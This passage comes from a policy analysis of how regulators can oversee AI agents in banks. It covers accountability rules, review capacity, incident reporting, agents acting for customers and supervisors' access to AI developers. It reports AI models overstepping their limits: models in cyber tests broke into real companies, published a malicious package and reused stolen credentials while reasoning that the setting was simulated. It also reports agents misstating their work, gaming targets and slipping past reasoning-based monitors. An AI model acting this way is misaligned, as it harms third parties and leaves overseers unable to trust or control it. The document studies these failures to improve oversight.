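It is only partly right about senior managers. A manager might test the agent thoroughly, cap its payments, remove stored passwords, hire outsiders to attack the system and rehearse shutting it down. If the agent still exploits a flaw that nobody knew about, the manager has taken reasonable steps and the regulator has no case. Parliament intended the regime to work this way, punishing managers for their own failings and not for bad luck.

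With human staff, however, the employee who did the harm can also be held responsible. Adoboli went to prison and UBS paid the fines. If an agent had done the same, and UBS's managers had been careful, nobody would have broken the conduct rules, which apply to almost every employee. The only penalty would have fallen on the bank, and in practice on its shareholders.

One reply is that a manager chooses whether to use an unpredictable agent, and can keep it away from payments if they cannot foresee what it will do. This is a good reply while few banks use such agents, but it weakens as more do, because the regime compares a manager with a reasonable person in the same job. If every large bank lets agents move money, a regulator will struggle to call one manager's decision to do so unreasonable.

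It is also unclear what counts as reasonable steps. In January 2026, the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned on AI in retail finance, found that no firm wanted to change the accountability model. Mills agreed that the regime still applies, but wrote that firms and regulators must work through how it operates as systems become more autonomous. In late November, the FCA stressed that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

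More guidance would help with limits, records and ownership, but it cannot give managers a reliable way to predict an agent's behaviour, because none exists. The regime's concept of "reasonable steps" is right, but some of the steps a careful manager would want to take are not yet possible.

The United States has no comparable regime, although its agencies can fine or ban individual bankers for their own misconduct. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. Under the OCC's framework, a bank "may" identify accountable executives but is not required to.

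### How many payments can people approve?

The most common safeguard is to have a person approve each action. Suppose a bank has ten reviewers and an agent that proposes 6,000 payments a day, of which 12 are harmful. A careful review takes four minutes, so a reviewer who can do six hours of reviews a day can check 90 payments. The bank would need 67 reviewers to check every payment.

Those ten could carefully review 900 payments or look at all 6,000 for 36 seconds each. Assume that a careful review catches 90% of harmful payments and a quick one catches 30%. Assume also that the 900 payments the bank ranks as riskiest include 80% of the harmful ones.

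| What the ten reviewers do | Payments reviewed | Harmful payments stopped, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Review every payment quickly | 6,000 | 3.6 |
| Review a random sample carefully | 900 | 1.6 |
| Review the riskiest payments carefully | 900 | 8.6 |

So the bank that requires "human approval" of every payment would miss more than two-thirds of the harmful ones. It would catch far more by approving most payments automatically and having people concentrate on the rest. But if the ranking relies on the agent's own descriptions, and the agent describes harmful payments as routine, the third method might do no better than a random sample.

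Ten reviewers can no longer carefully approve every payment once there are 900 a day. The number would be lower for payments that take longer to check, such as a loan to a company. Reviewers may also get careless, since 499 out of every 500 payments they see are fine. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests adjusting the level of human involvement to factors such as the volume of work and whether the action is reversible.

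### How fast can people step in?

A bank can instead let the agent act while someone watches. The limit then is speed. If an agent makes r payments a minute with an average value of v, and people need t minutes to notice a problem, understand it and stop the agent, the bank loses up to

r × v × t.

Suppose the agent makes a £20,000 payment every two seconds, and people need eight minutes to stop it. By then it could have sent 240 bad payments worth £4.8 million. Limiting the possible loss to £100,000 would mean allowing the agent only five payments in those eight minutes, or one every 96 seconds. Most British bank transfers arrive almost at once, and the sender has no right to take them back.

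Eight minutes may be optimistic. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital switched on faulty trading software, which made more than four million unintended trades in about 45 minutes. Knight's staff could see something was wrong and had the authority to stop it, but they couldn't find the cause, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

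Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) argues that having people review each decision stops working when an agent makes many decisions a minute, and that regulators are shifting their attention to objectives, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Mills describes a similar progression in which people first operate AI as a tool, then approve what it prepares, and finally only observe it. At each step, people have less chance to prevent a particular mistake, so the limits they set beforehand matter more.

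The bank needs software that stops fast agents automatically. A program could freeze all payments as soon as the day's total passed £100,000, even if nobody knew why it had. People could then take their time deciding whether to restart the agent. Knight Capital would have lost far less with a crude limit like this.

### When Anthropic's models broke into real systems

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards, as is standard for such tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

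Claude Opus 4.7 was searching for a fictional company and found a real one with a similar name. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another model attacked outside accounts and stopped after identifying them as real.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the setting was real, the model more readily acknowledged possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

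Anthropic identified biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and it found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 episode, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though always after stating that the setting was simulated.

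None of the instructions stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clear written limits therefore seem worth having for a bank's agents, even though they would not have been enough for Mythos 5.

Anthropic also tested several automatic monitors on the incidents. Its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and another tool, which blocks dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code, would have stopped two of the three main incidents. But one set of monitors that relied on models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims about a simulation led them to classify its actions as harmless. A human reviewer reading the same explanation might well have believed it.

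### How would a bank's incident rules classify this?

Suppose a bank's security team uses an agent to look for weaknesses in a copy of the bank's network. The copy is connected to the internet by mistake, and the agent breaks into an unrelated company.

The British incident rules that take effect in March 2027 would probably not cover this incident, because the bank's own services carry on and the victim is not one of its users. In the United States, a bank must notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted its business, or is reasonably likely to, but this incident has not done so.

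British firms also have a general duty to tell their regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. That duty would apply to the break-in, but the bank has to judge for itself what the duty covers. The table compares the break-in with two variations.

| What the agent does | British incident rules | US 36-hour rule | British general duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into an unrelated company | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
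| Deletes the bank's own customers' records | Covered if serious enough | Covered if it materially disrupts the bank's business | Covered |
| Tries to break in, but a firewall stops it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it reveals a significant weakness |

A supervisor would learn as much about the agent from the failed attempt as from the successful one, but is less likely to find out about the failed one.

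Even a prompt and honest report could give the wrong cause. When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to a security failure and two alignment problems. The September assessment concluded that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. A bank that reported within days would probably blame the internet connection, and its supervisor would see a fault the bank had already fixed.

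Correcting a misconfigured internet connection would not correct the agent's behaviour. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions.

A bank might also not know that it had anything to report. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Few banks could search that many transcripts, and many may not keep them.

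### Agents that work for customers

A bank also has to deal with agents it did not choose. A customer can ask a personal AI agent to pay bills or move savings, and the agent may log in with the customer's own password. The agent then looks to the bank like an ordinary customer.

According to Albu, the FCA has asked firms to prepare for this by considering how they can tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liability they would take on. The FCA has not answered these questions itself.

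The hardest of these questions is whether the customer consented. Suppose a customer tells her agent to find the best rate for her savings, and it puts £8,000 into a five-year bond that she cannot cash in early, although she never agreed to lock up the money.

Under American rules on electronic payments, if a customer gives someone her password, the bank can generally treat that person's transfers as authorised until she tells it otherwise. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) quotes a banking source who applies the same reasoning to AI agents. The customer would then bear the loss, unless she could recover it from the agent's provider.

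British rules focus on whether the customer consented to the payment. If she did not, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next working day, unless she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her password. A correct password does not necessarily prove consent. She might therefore have a claim, though the bank could reply that her instruction covered the bond.

British banks must usually reimburse consumers up to £85,000 if a fraudster tricks them into sending money. If the fraudster instead uses a fake savings website to trick a consumer's AI agent, the consumer may never see the site. The rules refer to deceiving a consumer, and it is unclear whether deceiving her agent counts.

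Large American banks responded in October by restricting agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions, but lets some providers read account data with the customer's permission. Bank of America is limiting agents' access until it has settled who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan is blocking outside agents while it builds its own protections. *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports similar restrictions at some of Canada's largest banks.

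There is little evidence of harm so far. Dunya News relayed an Axios report that some agents had attempted actions that appeared independent of their users' instructions. But Morgan Stanley had seen no rogue agents, according to a person familiar with the matter, and the chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab said the firm had blocked "not many".

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and an agent could easily move that money somewhere that does. Paying 3% on it would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The safety concerns may still be valid, but a regulator should be slow to accept them as grounds for a permanent ban when the banks raising them would gain so much from it. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions,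 according to Albu, and officials think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

British banks have less freedom to do the same. Open banking rules generally require them to let authorised payment companies act for customers who consent, unless the banks have evidence of fraud or unauthorised access. An agent's provider could therefore get access by becoming authorised, which would also give the FCA a firm to supervise. Until then, customers may be less protected than they think. Mills found that around 26% of consumers trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, though few realise they would have no formal route to compensation.

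### When every agent complies and the result does not

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when several agents share a task. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), written at the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, proves that every agent in a group can pass its own checks while the group breaks a rule.

The proof uses lending as an example. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has short credit histories, so the bank's estimates for it are less certain. Each agent subtracts a margin for uncertainty from an applicant's score and approves anyone whose adjusted score is above a threshold. Each agent's monitor checks only that applicants with the same adjusted score get the same decision, so every agent always passes.

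Suppose true scores average 600 with a standard deviation of 50, both for applicants with long histories and for those with short ones. The threshold is 580, and the margin is 10 points for the first group and 40 for the second. The first group then needs a true score of 590 and the second needs 620, so the agents approve about 58% of the first group and 34% of the second. If most of the second group are recent immigrants, the bank may have broken anti-discrimination law, even though no check failed.

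The researchers call the result deliberately modest. A single agent would produce the same gap, so the proof is mainly a warning about checks that look at one decision at a time. A bank could find the gap by comparing approval rates for the two groups.

A more distinctive danger of using several agents is that their permissions combine. Suppose one agent reads suppliers' emails and marks requests as genuine, a second updates bank details when a request is marked as genuine, and a third pays invoices to the details on file. A fraudster who fools the first agent gets paid by the third, yet each owner can show that their agent did what it was allowed to do. British rules require large banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for each activity, so someone formally answers for the whole chain. But that manager may receive a satisfactory report on each agent and no report on how the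 agents work together.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues suggest monitoring the whole group and comparing its behaviour with what the bank expects. One of their measures is 1 when the two match exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. It needs careful settings because if a bank expected to approve half of its applicants and approved only 35%, the measure would fall only to about 0.98. They tested the approach in simulations and don't claim that it works in a real bank.

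The chain may also run through several companies. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, whereas in practice one agent often splits up a request and passes the parts to agents that other companies built. A regulated bank would still answer for work it had outsourced, but a customer whose personal agent had divided a request this way might not know whom to sue.

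Agents in a group can also behave worse than they would alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared teams with single agents at a simulated consultancy and a software company. Across all twelve tasks, teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* (2026) gives the scores for one task, which involved making loans more profitable. On scales from 0 to 1, a single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while a team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. A bank that tested each agent separately would miss the drop in ethics, and one that looked only at profit would prefer the team.

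Agents may treat other agents' behaviour as permission. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an OpenAI agent that reasoned it should continue a real cyberattack because its peers were doing so.

*Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* attributes teams' lower ethics scores to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that when several agents share a task, none is clearly responsible for the result. A bank could try making one agent in each team responsible for safety, but a senior manager would still have to check whether that agent was doing its job.

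## Can supervisors see and compel enough to enforce the rules they have?

A senior manager can show a supervisor only the evidence the bank holds, and the company that built an AI agent's model holds much of the evidence about the agent. Suppose the bank that uses an agent to decide on payment breaks is renting the underlying model from an American developer through a cloud provider. An FCA supervisor wants to know how often the model broke its instructions in the developer's alignment tests, and whether the developer has compared those results with real use.

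### Following one request for test results

Under section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA and the PRA can order a firm they regulate to hand over information they reasonably need. A confidentiality clause in the bank's contract with its supplier generally doesn't excuse it from answering. But the bank can hand over only what it has, which here is its own validation file, the developer's public report on the model and a data security certificate, which covers who can read the bank's data but not how the model behaves.

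So the bank asks the developer, but it can insist only on what its contract allows. The PRA expects contracts for material outsourcing to give the bank, its auditors and its regulators rights of access, audit and information. But the bank may not have classed the model as material outsourcing, and its contract may be with the cloud provider, which did not run the alignment tests. Even if the contract has a good audit clause, the developer could argue that tests on a model it sells to everyone are its own research and a trade secret.

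A skilled-person report is probably the supervisor's best existing way to reach the developer without relying on the bank. If the FCA orders one, anyone who provides relevant services to the bank has a legal duty to give the skilled person reasonable help, and a court can enforce that duty. This would be slow against a company whose staff and records are in California, and the two sides could argue for months about what help is reasonable. The PRA can separately demand information directly from companies that serve banks, but only where the service, or its failure, would be likely to seriously threaten financial stability. One bank's agent for payment breaks would fall far short of that threshold.

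Even if the developer gives in and sends the results, the FCA cannot simply forward them to the other banks that use the same model, of which there may be forty. With some exceptions, the law bars the FCA from disclosing confidential information without consent. The FCA could publish a summary that identifies nobody, or ask the other banks more specific questions.

### Direct powers over suppliers

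The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 dealt with part of this problem. The Treasury can now designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the supplier jointly. Their requirements include scenario tests, incident reports, self-assessments and skilled-person reviews, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

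The first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026, eighteen months after the regime came into force. They cover British or European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock supplies investment firms with its Aladdin portfolio software, and Form3 runs payment systems.

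None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models, and their clouds also sell access to other companies' models. But the Treasury designates individual legal entities, as it explained in a letter quoted in the law firm HSF Kramer's article *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). The Google entity on the list is Google Cloud EMEA Limited, whereas Google DeepMind trains and tests the Gemini models.

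The European Union has a similar regime in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. American agencies rely on the Bank Service Company Act of 1962.

| Regime | Suppliers covered | What authorities can do | Reach over a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | Nine designated companies | Demand information, order reviews, make rules, censure a supplier or restrict its services; no fines | Only where it affects the resilience of a systemic service |
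| EU DORA | 19 on the first list, from November 2025 | Demand information, inspect and make recommendations; daily penalties for refusing to cooperate | Mainly where it affects the security or continuity of technology services, or the data in them |
| US Bank Service Company Act | Companies that perform certain services for banks; no designation needed | Examine the service as if the bank performed it itself | Potentially wide, if the service falls within the Act |

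The EU's first list also had no stand-alone AI developer and consisted mostly of cloud, software, data and telecommunications companies. DORA's daily penalty can reach 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with yearly sales of €36.5 billion, that is €1 million a day, which should be enough to make most suppliers hand over documents.

British authorities could use harsher measures. The strongest is to stop a critical supplier from serving financial firms, but that would be awkward because the Treasury designates suppliers as critical when those firms cannot easily do without them. Public criticism is more realistic, and a cloud company that sells reliability would take it seriously.

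### Availability and behaviour

Designating a supplier as a critical third party covers its model's availability much more clearly than the model's behaviour. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits oversight to the resilience of the services a supplier provides to British financial firms. The regime plainly applies if a designated supplier's model goes down for a day and payments stop, but a supplier whose model runs all day and wrongly refuses payment breaks has still delivered a resilient service.

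A determined supervisor could read the regime broadly enough to cover some alignment failures. Breeden told the Treasury Committee that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure or disruption of its services posed a risk to financial stability, and a model that misled fifty banks at once would arguably have failed. The British rules also count serious harm to the integrity of firms' data as an incident, so they would cover an agent that corrupted a bank's ledger. Critical suppliers have to manage both changes to their systemic services and risks from their own suppliers, so a supervisor could ask a cloud company what it checks before replacing one version of a model with another.

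These powers are useful, but they are all based on the risk of disruption. A supervisor might lack the legal authority to ask whether a model behaves differently when tested, unless the answer bore on resilience. The Treasury could not remove this limit on scope just by designating OpenAI or Anthropic.

Designation would still help, because it would give the three authorities direct contact with the developer and a right to information, and a developer is unlikely to withhold a worrying test result by disputing the meaning of "resilience". Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, said in July that the government may one day need to consider designating specific AI firms, according to HSF Kramer. The Treasury wants to keep the number of designated suppliers small, and the authorities have yet to settle how to recover the cost of overseeing them. Financial News' *Regulators seek views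 on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

### When a technology company needs authorisation

Designation is different from authorisation, which is the permission a company needs before it carries on a regulated activity such as taking deposits or arranging investments. A developer that only sells access to its model does not need authorisation, no matter how many banks depend on the model.

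Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, warns that AI blurs the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity, because general-purpose tools could shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight. His first recommendation to the FCA is to secure and adapt that boundary. The same chatbot can explain what a bond is, which falls outside regulation, and within a minute tell a customer to buy a particular bond, which may fall inside it.

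Authorising a developer would strengthen the supervisor's request for information more than designating it would. The power in section 165 extends to other companies in an authorised firm's group. If a developer set up a British subsidiary to arrange investments, the FCA could ask the subsidiary's parent for alignment test results that bore on that business. A bank that only rents the same model has no such power over the developer. Developers can avoid authorisation by leaving the regulated activity to their customers, which most would probably prefer anyway.

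### How well banks know the models they buy

Without direct access, supervisors depend on what banks know about their own AI. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that only 34% of firms in the 2024 survey claimed to understand their AI completely, and that the rest lacked full understanding mainly because they used models from outside suppliers.

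The Bank of England and the FCA published their next survey on 26 October 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built, but only 24% claimed deep knowledge of those they had bought. For bought systems, 81% relied on contracts and vendor assurances. The questions changed between the two surveys, so the figures do not show whether understanding has improved.

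Firms know least about systems from outside suppliers, which they increasingly use for their most important work. These suppliers provided 39% of all reported systems but 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Among respondents, 54% had difficulty applying model risk principles to vendors' models.

Firms also decide for themselves which systems are material. They rated about 7% of their systems material in 2026, down from 16% two years earlier, although the number of material systems rose. The most innocent explanation is that they have added many minor tools. A supervisor should still check a few systems with low ratings, because a low rating means less testing.

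DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) also describes a gap between policy and practice. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. If a bank doesn't monitor its agent, it has nothing to send when the FCA asks how the agent behaves in use, and giving the FCA more legal power would not change that.

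Although 80% of those firms had deployed agents, only 2%, or about two firms, had given any agent broad autonomy. No more than 9%, or about nine firms, used agents or planned to within a year for any one sensitive activity, such as making trades or starting payments. Supervisors could, for now, visit all the surveyed firms in any of these small groups, though the survey did not cover every British firm.

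### Staff, skill and will

The FCA has about 5,000 staff and oversees the conduct of roughly 42,000 firms. Few of those staff need to test a language model or would be able to, so total headcount is a poor guide to the FCA's capacity for that work. The PRA can bring in outside skilled persons at the bank's expense, but developers are hiring the same specialists it would want.

The US Federal Reserve announced in October 2025 that it would cut the supervision and regulation staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30%, to around 350, by the end of 2026. Most examiners work at the regional reserve banks, so the cut does not directly reduce the number of examinations. But fewer people will be left to work out how examiners should approach a new technology, while the agencies' model guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

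Some American supervisors also lack legal authority. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed their oversight of AI in May 2025. It found two gaps at the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions (lenders owned by their customers). The agency's guidance on model risk was too limited in scope and detail, and it could not examine the technology companies that serve credit unions, a power it had held temporarily until the end of 2001. The GAO asked Congress to restore that power in 2015 and again in 2025. Credit unions rely heavily on technology from these companies, so their supervisor lacks access where it would be most useful.

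British regulators have not used all the authority they have had. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It called for FCA guidance, AI-specific stress tests, and the designation of major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. In April, Hillier complained of the Treasury's "apparent inertia", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

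Breeden rejected the charge, pointing out that the PRA had made AI a priority for its supervisors in 2026 and listing years of surveys, roundtables and joint work with industry. She partly agreed about stress tests. The Bank was analysing scenarios for the economy and financial markets, and working to bring AI into its tests of firms' operations and cyber defences.

The Committee had the stronger argument on suppliers, since the Treasury left the new powers unused for eighteen months. It was less fair to the Bank, which had studied AI at length. But most of the work Breeden listed gathers opinions and describes how firms use AI, and a stress test of falling share prices would not reveal an agent that misreports its work. The most relevant item is a project with foreign counterparts to simulate AI agents that trade in financial markets. The Bank wants to know when these agents would copy one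 another and make a crisis worse, and may explore what objectives would prevent this. A supervisor can run such experiments without a bank's permission or a developer's files.

### Live testing and AI-enabled supervision

The FCA gets closer to real systems through AI Live Testing. It announced the first group of firms in December 2025, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, and brought in Advai, a British company that tests AI systems, as its technical partner. Participating firms, which must still follow the usual rules, discuss with the FCA how they will evaluate a system, what could go wrong and how they will monitor it once customers are using it.

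For the agent that decides on payment breaks, this would be more useful than the developer's test results. The FCA could ask the bank to rerun a sample of live refusals as tests and see whether the agent's answers change. The results would describe that agent at that bank, and the bank would have agreed to the scrutiny in advance, which avoids a dispute over access.

The PRA has no equivalent to the FCA's testing scheme. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that firms at the PRA's roundtables saw no immediate need for a dedicated PRA scheme and preferred the FCA's. This is unsurprising, since few firms seek scrutiny from a second supervisor. The FCA's scheme suits systems that deal with customers. But an assistant that reports on a trading desk's hedges is mainly the PRA's concern, and its deception could go unnoticed for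 longer than a customer-facing system's.

Mills recommends expanding the FCA's AI Lab, which runs the live tests. He also proposes an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which the FCA would use AI to look for patterns across firms, emerging harms and risks that no single firm can see, with human supervisors still in charge. He argues that supervision has to cover shared models and infrastructure as well as individual firms. He notes that developers had released more than 20 frontier models since he began work in late 2025. The Bank and the FCA survey firms' use of AI every two years.

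There is a strong case for supervisors to compare data across firms. If one vendor's update makes agents at thirty banks refuse slightly more borrowers, each bank can explain away its own small change, but a supervisor with figures from all thirty would see that the changes happened in the same week. The banks would need to record which model version made each decision, and ordinary statistics could then handle most of the analysis.

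### Would the supervisors' own tools fail in the same ways?

Supervisors have begun to use language models themselves. Breeden wrote that the Bank had given staff off-the-shelf AI assistants for tasks such as summarising and writing code, and that the PRA was exploring language models to extract data and answer plain-English questions. American regulators told the GAO that their staff consider AI outputs only alongside other information.

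Supervisors will probably buy many of these tools from the companies that supply the banks, or build them on the same models. Suppose a bank's AI monitor and the FCA's tool each miss 10% of the false reports the bank's agents write. If the misses are unrelated, 1% of false reports get past both tools, but if the tools run on the same model and miss the same reports, 10% do.

A supervisor's agent could also deceive its user. If it could not open a third of a bank's board papers, it might summarise the rest and describe the review as complete, like the agents that hid a broken download tool. If the FCA rewarded a tool for alerts that staff confirm, the tool might game that target by raising only the obvious ones. A supervisory agent that exceeded its permissions would also have many banks' confidential information within reach.

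Staff shortages still limit supervisors even when the tool is honest and quite accurate. Suppose it reads 200,000 documents, of which 100 contain a false account from an AI agent. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others, or 3,998 documents. Only about one in 45 flagged documents is then a real case. If a supervisor needs an hour to review each one, reviewing them all would take one person more than two years of work.

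Supervisors still have reason to use AI tools despite these problems, because without them the documents would mostly go unread. A supervisor can test a tool by hiding known false reports among the real ones and counting how many it finds. It can also choose a model from a different vendor than the ones used by the banks it is checking. SS1/23 does not bind the PRA, but the PRA could reasonably apply it to its own tools, and would learn what compliance requires of banks.

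Some checks don't require a language model. British rules require both sides of most derivatives trades between financial firms to report the trade to a central database, which tries to match the two reports. If a bank's AI assistant invented a hedge, it would go unmatched, and the assistant could not edit the other side's report.

### What more staff or power would change

A direct right to information from AI developers would solve most of the supervisor's initial problem. The FCA could get the test results within days, learn which failures the developer already knew about, and require notice before a new version reached the banks. It could make one request on behalf of forty banks and, if the secrecy rules were changed, share its findings with them. Restoring the power that lapsed in 2001 would be a sensible start for American credit unions.

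More technical staff would help supervisors read the answers and make it practical to check decisions directly. The sample of 59 qualifying borrowers' cases per bank would probably expose the faulty payment-break agent. For twenty banks, that comes to 1,180 cases, which one reviewer could finish in about four months at half an hour each. The FCA already has the legal power to demand the files, so it only has to decide to do so.

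However much staff or power a supervisor had, the developer's test results would still not be a reliable guide to what the model does at a bank. Even with Anthropic's internal risk report, METR's reviewers could not rule out misalignment, and a supervisor with less experience of such tests should not expect to do better. Hiring more examiners would also not make it unlawful for two banks' pricing models to arrive at the same low savings rate without an agreement.

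Supervisors should start by asking which failures the developer saw in real use that its tests had missed, and then look for those failures in the bank's own decisions. This would be more useful than demanding every alignment test the developer has run, which would produce thousands of pages whose length a bank or supervisor might mistake for assurance.

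## Should supervisors write rules that name these failures?

SS1/23 and the Consumer Duty would both apply to an agent that decides on payment breaks, but neither mentions sandbagging, specification gaming or deception by software. Supervisors could name these failures without writing rules about AI. The law on defeat devices describes what a device does to a car's emission controls, whatever the device is made of. A banking rule could require that every reported trade match an independent record, and it would apply whether the mismatch came from Adoboli, a faulty spreadsheet or an AI assistant.

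Most of the public debate has been about whether to have special rules for AI at all.

### Why firms and regulators prefer neutral rules

One argument for neutral rules is that they last longer. UK Finance, which represents about 300 firms, told British regulators in *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) that technology-agnostic law is a strong foundation for agents, and warned against issuing guidance too early. In a separate response, it said detailed rules written in advance would be difficult to get right because it is hard to predict the market years ahead. Breeden made much the same case for the Bank of England's model risk principles.

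The record mostly supports technology-neutral rules. The PRA wrote SS1/23 before AI agents were common in banks, yet its definition of a model can cover them. Existing resilience rules were also enough for British and European authorities to respond to Mythos within months.

Another argument is equal treatment. Suppose a bank can collect debts with an AI agent or a call centre, and both sometimes mislead debtors. A rule that required extra testing only for the agent would give the bank a reason to keep the call centre, even if the call centre's staff misled more people. UK Finance calls this principle "same risk, same regulation", but it uses the phrase to argue for extending regulation to new services that come between banks and their customers. Equal treatment can also justify tighter limits on banks' own agents. Ravi Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), asked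 why anyone would give an AI agent looser boundaries than they would give an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*).

Neutral rules are also supposed to leave room to innovate. The firms at the Bank of England's three roundtables in late 2025 thought the PRA's rules did this, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. But they reported that their risk departments were cautious about AI, which could delay its use. One possible reason was a wish to show full compliance with supervisors' expectations. UK Finance warned that uncertainty about how existing rules apply to agents can discourage investment. A compliance officer who doesn't know what would satisfy the supervisor has good reason to refuse a new use of AI, so general rules can slow innovation.

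### What a general duty leaves out

Suppose two banks want to use the payment-break agent. One validates it on 500 invented borrowers. The other also runs it alongside its staff for a month to see whether it behaves the same way on real requests. Both can reasonably argue that they have validated the agent, and SS1/23 gives the PRA little basis for telling the first bank it should have run the month-long trial too.

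Several firms at the roundtables thought their traditional approach to validation, which relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread. They suggested putting more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. UK Finance warns that agents may go against a user's actual intent while technically fulfilling their assigned goals, which describes specification gaming without using the term.

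UK Finance wants regulators to clear up such uncertainties by talking to industry instead of issuing guidance. These talks would mainly help the firms that take part. A small online lender that wasn't invited would still have only the general duty to work from. Some firms at the roundtables suggested that supervisors share examples of good and bad practice, which would reach more people. The FCA has since begun doing this.

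Detailed rules also carry risks. If a supervisor prescribed one test for sandbagging, developers would probably train their models on it, as Volkswagen designed its software around the emissions test, and a pass would soon mean little. A list of five failures might also lead banks to overlook a sixth. Supervisors can reduce both risks by naming the failures without prescribing how to test for them, and by keeping the general duty for everything else.

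Naming a technology in a rule is harder than naming a failure, because the rule then has to define the technology. UK Finance points out that "agentic AI" has no agreed definition, and that people disagree on whether it means the same as "AI agent". American banks already face this difficulty. One federal text excludes generative and agentic AI and another addresses it, so a bank has to classify a tool before it knows which text is relevant. A rule about false reports would not require that step, because whether a report is false doesn't depend on the kind of software that wrote it.

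### Two kinds of AI in a simulated run

The best argument for paying attention to the technology is that two kinds of AI can fail in opposite ways in the same situation. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated mutual fund investors as AI agents that each decided independently whether to redeem their shares or stay invested.

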